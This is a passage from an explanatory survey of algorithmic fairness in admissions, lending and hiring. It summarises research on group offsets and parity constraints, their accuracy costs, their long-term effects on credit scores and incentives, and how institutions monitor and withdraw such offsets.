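with λ set to 100. When they considered one characteristic at a time, the best bonuses were 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The last applicant admitted had between 722 and 733 points and the top applicant had 833, so the income bonus was more than a quarter of the distance between them.

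These bonuses almost eliminated the differences in selection rates with little loss in expected first-year grades. For income and school type, they did better than changing the weights on the tests, an alternative that doesn't use group membership. When the researchers set all three bonuses together, the amounts fell to 16, 26 and 7 points, presumably because many applicants qualified for more than one.

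Mathioudakis and colleagues also prove that for every bonus there is a quota that admits exactly the same people, so a university has no reason to prefer one to the other on cost.

The small loss is a prediction, because the university did not adopt these bonuses. The researchers estimated performance from the grades of admitted students, few of whom had scores like those of some applicants a bonus would let in. Their model also assumes that applicants with the same scores will earn the same grades whatever their background. If students from public schools do better than others with the same scores, the bonus lowers average grades by less than the study estimates, and may even raise them.

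### Separating the cost of parity from the cost of a poor method

A model trained to meet a parity constraint may lose accuracy because of the constraint or because the training method works badly. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these apart by estimating the lowest error rate any policy could achieve at a given level of inequality between groups.

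The method needs only each person's group and predicted probability of success. It finds the group thresholds with a search like that of Zeng and colleagues, setting them on one part of the data and measuring their errors on another.

The researchers tested this on simulated data, a set of images that many people had labelled, and the Adult census data. Their method had lower estimated error rates than three published methods at the same level of inequality. A fourth method gave even lower error estimates for equal selection rates, but it calculates a bound that real policies may not be able to reach.

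Several of the published methods also made more errors than necessary even without a fairness constraint. An institution using one of them could blame parity for errors that the training method caused. The estimate still depends on good probabilities. For the census data, these came from a simple statistical model, and better predictions would change the estimate.

### Counting the benefits to applicants

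Accuracy and profit don't measure how decisions affect applicants. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) evaluate outcomes separately for the decision maker, the applicants and a social planner who compares the groups' welfare. The planner can be egalitarian, aiming to minimise the difference in welfare between groups, or Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls), aiming to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

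On German Credit, a standard set of loan records, policies with separate thresholds for each group could serve the Rawlsian goal of helping the worse-off group while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum profit. Eliminating the difference between the groups left the lender with less than 75%.

The researchers also tested policies that decide partly at random, with the chance of selection rising gradually around the cut-off. These often gave better compromises for the egalitarian goal but made little difference for the Rawlsian one. An institution would have to decide whether applicants should accept a lottery in exchange for a smaller gap.

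The exact percentages depend on the values that the researchers assigned to outcomes such as a repaid loan or a refusal. The researchers recommend that the parties look at the available trade-offs before choosing a fairness rule, and an institution could do this with its own figures. None of these studies followed an institution that had adopted an offset, so all of these costs are estimates from records, benchmarks or simulations.

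### When a group adjustment raises quality

An adjustment can improve the results of an institution that misinterprets its data. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues study selection when one group's scores contain more random error than the other's, in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. A selector who ignores this difference and takes the highest scores will choose too many people from the group with noisier scores, because larger errors produce more very high scores.

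Suppose two groups are the same size, and ability in each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. One group's scores measure ability exactly, while the other's contain enough error to raise their standard deviation to two. The institution selects the top 10%.

| Rule | Selected, noisy group | Selected, precise group | Average ability of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 17% | 3% | 0.96 |
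| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| Highest expected ability | 3% | 17% | 1.44 |

Equal selection rates raise the average ability of those selected by more than a third compared with taking the highest scores. The best rule multiplies each score in the noisy group by a quarter, because only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflects ability. Compared with this rule, equal selection rates lower average ability by about 8%.

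Whether equal rates raise or lower quality therefore depends on which selection rule the institution used before. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, when the groups are equally able and the scores are unbiased, equal rates give higher quality than taking the highest scores unless the institution selects exactly half of the applicants. They also show that, if the institution selects at most half of its applicants and the noisy group is a minority, the best rule achieves at most twice the quality of equal rates.

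A test of cases outside this theory used the results of 384,977 candidates in a 2009 Indian entrance exam. It treated the marks as true ability and added artificial errors, up to ten times as large for women as for men. With large errors for women and few places, equal selection rates raised average quality by up to about 20%. When the errors were the same size for both groups, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more men had very high marks.

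These gains don't necessarily go to the disadvantaged group. In the table, the noisy group loses places under equal rates, and an institution with less experience of minority applicants may well find them harder to assess. An adjustment is more likely to help both a group and the institution when the institution systematically underrates that group. According to Emelianov and colleagues, earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that requiring a selector to interview at least one member of an underrated group can raise the quality of those chosen if the bias is strong enough.

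### When the measured loss is wrong

Biased records can make the loss from an offset look larger than it is, as in the COMPAS example. Suppose again that the lender's records miss one in ten of group B's repayments. With the deduction of 0.14, the 280 people in group B who gain loans have a recorded repayment rate of 61.5%, but their true rate is 61.5 / 0.9 = 68.3%. The 280 people in group A who lose loans would have repaid 68.5% of the time. The true loss is therefore half a repayment, while the recorded loss is 20. With the deduction of 0.20, the true loss is 13 repayments, compared with a recorded loss of 40.

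The error can also make the loss look too small. If the records instead miss one in ten of group A's repayments, the true loss from the smaller deduction is about 41 repayments, twice the measured loss.

The estimate of a 9% increase in violent crime in Broward County would likewise be too high if arrests overstate the risk from black defendants. Emelianov and colleagues cite two studies of biased labels in which a fairness constraint made predictions more accurate.

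### How a constraint can harm the group it is meant to help

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that a fairness rule can immediately reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the regulator misjudges what applicants value.

In their example, each group has three equally common types of borrower, which the bank can tell apart. In the advantaged group, two types repay 75% of the time and the third repays 25% of the time. In the disadvantaged group, one type always repays and the other two never do. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends to anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. It therefore lends to two thirds of the advantaged group and one third of the disadvantaged group.

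Suppose everyone benefits equally from a loan, but the regulator requires equal true positive rates. The bank already funds everyone in the disadvantaged group who would repay, but only six in seven of those who would repay in the advantaged group. The advantaged group therefore has the lower true positive rate, so it needs help by the regulator's measure.

With 300 people in each group, the bank could equalise the rates by lending to the 100 riskiest people in the advantaged group, which would cost it 125. Instead, it refuses about 14 of the 100 reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group, because that costs only 14. This lowers the share of the disadvantaged group with loans from 33% to 29%.

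Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the rule can't make the disadvantaged group worse off if the regulator's measure correctly identifies which group that is. Everyone in that group who would have received a loan without the rule then still receives one. The authors consider the most profit the bank can make from each group at every level of welfare. This profit is highest at the level the bank would choose without the rule and falls on either side. A bank that must give both groups the same level therefore chooses one between the two original levels, which can't be worse for the disadvantaged group.

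The regulator can identify the disadvantaged group with only approximate knowledge of people's preferences. Suppose its estimate of each person's benefit is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If one group's estimated welfare is more than 1.5², or 2.25, times the other's, the group with the lower estimate is in fact worse off.

This guarantee assumes that a loan benefits the borrower on average, given what the bank knows about them. In the lender's accounts, the deduction of 0.14 gives group B 172 more repaid loans and 108 more defaults. If a default harms a borrower more than 1.6 times as much as a repaid loan helps, the additional loans leave group B worse off, even without counting any later damage to credit scores. An institution that wants to help a group should therefore count how many of the people it accepts later fail, as well as how many it accepts.

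### Levelling down

An institution can also reach equality by making one group worse off without making anyone else better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down* and object that it is hard to see the good in equality that benefits nobody. At the extreme, a bank could treat two groups equally by lending to no one.

The objection has less force when places are limited, because every place that an offset takes from one person goes to another. When there is no limit, the form of the offset matters. Take the same lender before group B's scores changed, again with 1,200 applicants from each group. It funds anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, earning 0.30 from a repaid loan and losing 0.70 on a default. Three different offsets would equalise the number of loans:

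| Offset | Loans to A | Loans to B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 400 | 110 |
| Deduct 0.10 for A | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Add 0.15 for B | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| Deduct 0.06 for A and add 0.06 for B | 560 | 560 | 98 |

The first offset is pure levelling down, because group A loses 400 loans, group B gains none, and the lender earns less. Under the second, nobody loses a loan, but it costs the lender the most and funds people in group B who are only 55% likely to repay. The third, which a parity constraint would produce, costs the lender the least. It takes 240 loans from group A and gives 160 to group B.

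Ben-Porat and colleagues' result explains why a profit-maximising lender would not choose pure levelling down under this kind of constraint. But the guarantee doesn't extend to every fairness rule. They show that forbidding the lender to use group membership can harm both groups, and they cite work by Hu and Chen in which tightening a limit on the difference between groups also made both worse off.

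A Rawlsian planner would see no benefit in the first offset, because it leaves group B no better off. An egalitarian planner who looked only at the gap would rate it as highly as the other two. An institution can rule out such offsets by requiring that an offset help the disadvantaged group as well as reduce the gap.

Levelling down is easier to defend when the better-off group had an unfair advantage. In the hospital example, some people in the favoured group got jobs only because colleagues' ratings were biased towards them. They lose out when the hospital deducts the bias, but they had no claim to be hired on those ratings. The objection to levelling down is stronger in the lender example, where the 400 people in group A who lose loans under the first offset were all at least 70% likely to repay.

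## How the effects change when people and institutions respond

An offset changes who gets loans, jobs and offers of admission, which affects later applicants. Borrowers' credit scores usually rise if they repay and fall if they default. Applicants who learn that the standard has moved may put more or less effort into meeting it. The institution may also change its practice, for example by retraining its model or looking for a cheaper way to meet a parity target.

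The right size for an offset depends on who applies and where the cut-off falls, so an offset that is right for today's applicants can be wrong a few years later.

### How lending changes credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study whether parity constraints help disadvantaged borrowers after they receive their loans. In their credit example, a borrower's score rises by c₊ points after repayment and falls by c₋ points after a default. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, that person's expected change is

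Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) − c₋ · (1 − ρ(x)).

People who don't get a loan keep their scores, so the expected change in a group's mean score is the sum of its borrowers' expected changes divided by the size of the group. Liu and colleagues plot this change against the share of the group that gets loans and call the result the *outcome curve*. If the lender starts with the highest scores, the curve first rises, because the safest borrowers gain the most. It peaks where the next borrower would gain nothing on average, and then falls. Where the curve is below zero, lending lowers the group's mean score.

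Each offset puts a group at a point on this curve. Suppose a repaid loan adds 4 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 6. Borrowers with more than a 60% chance of repaying then gain points on average. The example again uses the lender whose group B applicants score at most 70, with 1,200 applicants from each group and enough money for 1,200 loans. The last column repeats the calculation for defaults that remove 8 points.

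| Deduction for A | Loans to B | Lowest chance of repaying funded in B | Change in B's mean score | Change if a default costs 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 65% | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 60% | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| 0.14 | 480 | 58% | +0.16 | −0.13 |
| 0.20 | 600 | 55% | +0.13 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 800 | 50% | 0 | −0.53 |

With a deduction of 0.20, group B gets three times as many loans as it does without an offset, but its mean score rises by the same amount in both cases. With a deduction above 0.30, its mean score falls. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 8 points, group B's mean score falls with every offset in the table.

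Liu and colleagues prove that a lender without a parity constraint never causes a decline if it makes only loans that also benefit the borrower on average. They consider this condition plausible because a lender loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest when the borrower repays.

Equal selection rates can lower the disadvantaged group's mean score if lending to that group at the rate the lender would choose for the other group would lower it, and if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population. The common rate is then close to the one the lender would choose for the larger group alone. In the earlier example without a limit on loans, equal selection rates led the lender to set group B's cutoff at a 64% chance of repaying when the groups were the same size, but at 59% when group B was a fifth of applicants. If borrowers break even at 60%, loans to people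 at the cutoff help them in the first case and harm them in the second.

Equal true positive rates sometimes avoid a decline that equal selection rates would cause, but the reverse can also happen. Equal true positive rates can even result in fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than it would get without a constraint.

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150, so a borrower needs a two-thirds chance of repaying to break even. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank broke even at an 80% chance of repayment. In that case, equal selection rates lowered the mean score of black borrowers, while equal true positive rates had about the same effect on it as no constraint. When a default cost ten times what a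 repaid loan earned, the bank broke even at 91%, and neither constraint caused a decline. The scores and default rates were real, but the changes in scores were assumptions, so the test shows that a decline is possible at realistic default rates, not that one occurred.

These results do not apply equally to every kind of offset. In the main model, people with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group. If the score is the essential feature, the original objective already satisfies value-of-information fairness and needs no offset, so the risk of decline comes from offsets sized to equalise rates. Where repayment differs between groups at the same score, as in the lender's case, offsets chosen for either value-of-information fairness or equal rates can cause a decline.

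Measurement errors can make an offset more likely to help. If scores understate how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, the lender makes too few loans to that group and can lend more before the group's mean score starts to fall.

Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's score gain directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. The lender in the table would choose a deduction of 0.10, which costs it 10 of its 910 expected repayments. It could get a similar result by adding a multiple μ of the expected score change to the value of each loan to group B, which makes that value

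r + μ · (10r − 6),

where r is the chance of repayment. If the lender requires a value of at least c, it funds people in group B for whom r is at least (c + 6μ) / (1 + 10μ). When c is above 60%, this threshold stays above 60% however large μ is, so the lender never makes a loan that it expects to harm the borrower. A constant offset has no such limit.

### Standards and the incentive to qualify

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied a different response in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, people decide whether to become qualified, and the reward for doing so depends on the standard their group faces. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, restates the model. Everyone starts unqualified and can qualify at a personal cost. The employer sees each applicant's group and an imperfect signal, such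 as a test result. The incentive to qualify is

Pr(accepted | qualified) − Pr(accepted | unqualified).

In an invented example, qualified people get a clear pass on a test 40% of the time and an unclear result 60% of the time. Unqualified people get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise clearly fail. The cost of qualifying is spread evenly across people from zero to the full value of the job, so an incentive of 0.4 times that value leads 40% of people to qualify. The employer hires anyone with at least a 70% chance of being qualified.

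If the employer accepts unclear results, the incentive is 0.8 and 80% of people qualify. Someone with an unclear result then has a 92% chance of being qualified, so the employer is right to accept them. If the employer rejects unclear results, the incentive is 0.4 and only 40% qualify. The chance falls to 67%, so the employer is right to reject them. Both situations are *equilibria*, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

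In a *fair equilibrium*, both groups face the same standard and are equally qualified. In an *unfair equilibrium*, the employer accepts unclear results from one group but not the other. The groups began with the same costs and take the same test, but the stricter standard has made the group that faces it less qualified. The employer's data would correctly show this difference and appear to justify the stricter standard.

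Coate and Loury found that requiring equal acceptance rates does not rule out unfair equilibria. Suppose the employer accepts unclear results only from group A, and group B makes up a fifth of applicants. The employer hires 84% of group A and 16% of group B. If it has to equalise these rates, it loses least by hiring 84% of both. Only 52% of group B have a clear pass or an unclear result, so the employer must also hire many who clearly failed. Group B's incentive to qualify falls to 0.27, so only 27% of its next cohort qualify, and the employer has to hire even more people who failed. The share that qualifies then falls to 22% and settles at 20%, half its level before the rule.

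A small constant offset has the opposite effect in this example. If the employer adds 0.04 to the estimated chance for each applicant from group B, an unclear result counts as 71%, and the employer hires applicants who have one. The incentive rises to 0.8, so 80% of the next cohort qualify. The employer would then hire people with unclear results even without the offset, so it can withdraw the offset and the groups remain equal. The parity rule failed because it required a fixed hiring rate from group B no matter how few of its members qualified.

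The example assumes that applicants know the standard and respond to it, that qualifying is equally hard for both groups, and that the test is equally informative for both. A group with worse schools might not be able to respond.

Very low standards can reduce the incentive to qualify as much as very high ones. Zhu points out that an employer that accepted everyone in one group and nobody in the other would give neither group any reason to do so. Zhu therefore defines fairness as equal standards instead of equal incentives, and proposes a rule called *common identity*. For each application, the employer calculates the applicant's chance of being qualified as if they belonged to each group in turn. It then averages the results with fixed weights and applies one cut-off to everyone. For the lender with 80 loans, equal weights would have the same effect as the general formula for an offset.

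If the employer only hides group membership, an address or other proxy for it shifts the weights. Fixing the weights prevents this. The employer needs data on group membership to train the model, but doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

Zhu proves that this rule eliminates unfair equilibria in Coate and Loury's model, and that the result largely holds even with biased labels and unrepresentative data. The outcome still depends on the weights. In the example, an employer that put all the weight on group A would accept unclear results from everyone, while one that put it all on group B would reject them from everyone. Both outcomes are fair, but in the second only 40% of each group qualify.

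The rule also requires a regulator who can inspect the model's predictions. Earlier empirical studies that Zhu cites suggest the rule would raise the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate, but they treat people's qualifications as fixed, so they do not test its effect on incentives.

### When selection brings groups together

Coate and Loury's model describes one particular response to standards. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, allow many others. If π is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next round is

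π · f₁ + (1 − π) · f₀,

where f₁ is the chance that a qualified person remains qualified and f₀ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both can depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selects from that group. The groups may start at different levels but respond in the same way.

The institution can tell who is qualified and, without a constraint, selects exactly those people. If this pulls every group towards the same level, the groups converge without intervention. If a group can settle at several levels, groups that start far apart may remain unequal.

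To equalize selection rates, the institution can either reject some qualified people from the advantaged group or accept some unqualified people from the other. It chooses whichever reduces its payoff less. A lender that earns 0.30 from a qualified borrower and loses 0.70 on an unqualified one would accept unqualified people only if the advantaged group made up at least 70% of applicants.

Mouzannar and colleagues prove that rejecting qualified people generally leads to equality if qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified. But it does so by levelling down over time, because the policy treats the disadvantaged group no differently from before. That group ends up where it would have been anyway, and the advantaged group falls to the same level.

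Accepting unqualified people does not guarantee equality, and can even prevent groups from converging when they otherwise would have. If it does lead to equality, the groups end up at least as qualified as they would have been without the constraint. It can also benefit the institution in the long run if the constraint speeds up convergence that would otherwise have been slow.

When places are unlimited, the same contrast holds between a deduction for the advantaged group and a bonus for the disadvantaged one. A particular institution can't tell from the theory which response to expect. The work includes no model fitted to data, but it uses American degree rates to illustrate how slowly populations change. In 1967, 13% of men and 8% of women aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree, and the shares became equal only around 2015.

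Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions’ Policies and Population Qualifications*, study a penalty on institutions that is proportional to the gap in selection rates between groups. They find that a medium-sized penalty can be worse than either a small or a large one. In their example, the two groups are the same size, and each person is worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution. At first, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are worth +2.

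A penalty below 0.5 changes nothing, and the groups become equal over time. With a penalty above 1, the institution equalises selection rates immediately. With a penalty between 0.5 and 1, it accepts people worth −1 from the disadvantaged group but does nothing more to close the gap. The example assumes that selection makes these people more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to rise to +2. The other group's members at −1 are not selected, so they have better prospects. The groups therefore never become equal, and the gap in selection rates grows.

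The result depends on selection harming people near the margin. If selection instead makes people more likely to rise and less likely to fall, and they move at most one level at a time, the population stops changing only when the groups are equally qualified, whatever the penalty. Montaseri and Gohari use only numerical examples, so each institution would need its own data to determine whether selection helps or harms people near the margin.

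### When a fairer policy pays for itself

Two papers from 2026 examine when helping a disadvantaged group can also benefit the institution later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies that give different weights to fairness and are all on the Pareto frontier for today's population. They then re-evaluate each policy on the population it produces, and ask whether a fairer policy can now be better for both the institution and fairness.

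Under a Rawlsian measure of fairness, which considers the worst-off group, an offset's long-term effect depends on people at the institution's break-even point. If accepting them leads to smaller losses for the institution later than rejecting them would, then giving fairness too little weight hurts both the institution and the worst-off group. A small offset causes the institution almost no immediate loss, so even a modest future benefit can outweigh it.

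An egalitarian measure, which depends on the gap between groups, can also lead the institution to accept fewer people from the advantaged group. In that case, the gain from the disadvantaged group must exceed the loss from the advantaged group.

In tests on credit-score data with assumed score changes, small weights on fairness again did worse for both sides than larger ones when lenders counted costs only on the loans they made. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that an institution that measures its success by accuracy can gain when people become less qualified. Rejecting someone with a 50% chance of repaying is a mistake half the time, but if that chance falls to 10%, rejection is a mistake only one time in ten.

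*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores after each decision. It proves that meeting this limit in a single step can cost an institution nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many steps, the cost can be low if the institution invests in people who are not yet profitable but whose scores will rise on average. For example, if a lender breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment and borrowers break even at 60%, these are the people whose chance of repaying is between 60% and 70%.

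The model assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, that rejected people's scores stay the same, and that the lender keeps dealing with the same population. A real lender might take early losses and then lose borrowers to a competitor once their scores improve. Jabbari and Wang report supporting results from tests on synthetic and credit-score data, but these tests do not show that actual borrowers would respond as the model assumes.

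These results are compatible with the declines that Liu and colleagues found. A moderate offset extends selection to people who benefit from it, while a larger one also extends it to people who are likely to fail and be harmed.

### Applicants who improve or cheat

A lower threshold may change how people try to meet it. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models unqualified applicants who either try to improve or cheat, for example by paying someone else to sit an exam. Improvement succeeds with probability q, and the institution catches cheats with probability ε. If q + ε is at least 1, raising the threshold always leads to more cheating. Otherwise, as the threshold rises, cheating first increases and then decreases.

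An institution that anticipates this behaviour has three additional terms in its objective: a gain from people who successfully improve, a loss from those who try and fail, and a loss from those who cheat. Giving more weight to the first term lowers the threshold. Xie and colleagues identify conditions under which increasing this weight reduces both cheating and the gap between groups, even though the weight is the same for each group.

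The test of this idea on credit scores assumes q = 0.3, ε = 0.5 and a particular distribution of costs. In the third row, the weight on successful improvement is 50% higher.

| Policy | Unqualified who cheat, Caucasian | Unqualified who cheat, African American | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores applicants' responses | 33% | 51% | 13.6 points |
| Anticipates responses | 21% | 28% | 5.5 points |
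| Gives improvement extra weight | 14% | 16% | 2.8 points |

Anticipating responses increased the institution's utility in both groups, and adding the extra weight reversed only part of that increase. Much of the gap in this simulation therefore disappeared without a group-dependent offset. The scores were real, but the researchers simulated the cheating and the improvement, so an institution would first have to run experiments to estimate how its own applicants behave.

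### Monitoring, re-estimating and withdrawing an offset

An institution that uses an offset should track what happens to people after the decision as well as how many it selects. One possible measure is *qualification gain parity*, which *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines as equal average expected gains in qualification across groups over time. The institution should also look at each group's gain separately. In the lender's table, with a default costing 6 points, group A's mean score rises by 1.46 without an offset and by 0.83 with a deduction of 0.30. The deduction shrinks the difference between the groups' gains from 1.33 to 0.83, but group B's mean score does not rise under it.

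The institution should pay particular attention to the people it selects only because of the offset. If they fail so often that their later prospects get worse, the offset is too large to benefit them, regardless of its effect on selection rates. The institution also needs to track what happens to some rejected applicants, because the models above give different predictions for them. Changes in who applies, and in how well scores predict outcomes within each group, may indicate that applicants are responding to the standard.

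A lender using a constant offset mainly needs to re-estimate the gap in repayment rates between the two groups' borderline applicants. Even with 700 borderline borrowers in each group and repayment rates around 65%, the margin of error on that gap is about 5 percentage points. A small lender may need to combine several years of data or fit a model across a wider range of scores, and it shouldn't change the offset in response to differences smaller than the margin of error.

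The institution should also re-estimate the offset whenever the number of places, the applicant pool or the prediction model changes. In their earlier paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically because the way groups respond may change. Continuing to accept a few uncertain applicants would supply the outcome data needed for retraining.

Re-estimation should not automatically increase the offset whenever a group falls behind. In the hiring example, an automatic increase would repeat the mistake of the parity rule, which weakened the incentive to qualify as fewer people qualified. An institution can reduce this risk by fixing the offset for a set period, capping its size, and finding out why a gap has grown before responding.

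An offset sized by value-of-information fairness is no longer needed once group membership adds nothing to the essential features. The institution can check this by repeating the split-half test on recent data with the original objective. An offset based on a stated preference has no such end point, so whoever sets it needs to decide in advance what result would be enough to remove it.

Before withdrawing an offset, the institution can compare the decisions that the original and modified objectives produce for current applicants. If the decisions are almost the same, as they would be in the hiring example after one cohort, removing the offset has little immediate effect. If they still differ, the gap may reopen without the offset, because a group that has improved may not yet have reached a level it can sustain. Reducing the offset in steps and waiting for outcomes after each step would let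 the institution notice the gap reopening while the change is still small enough to reverse.
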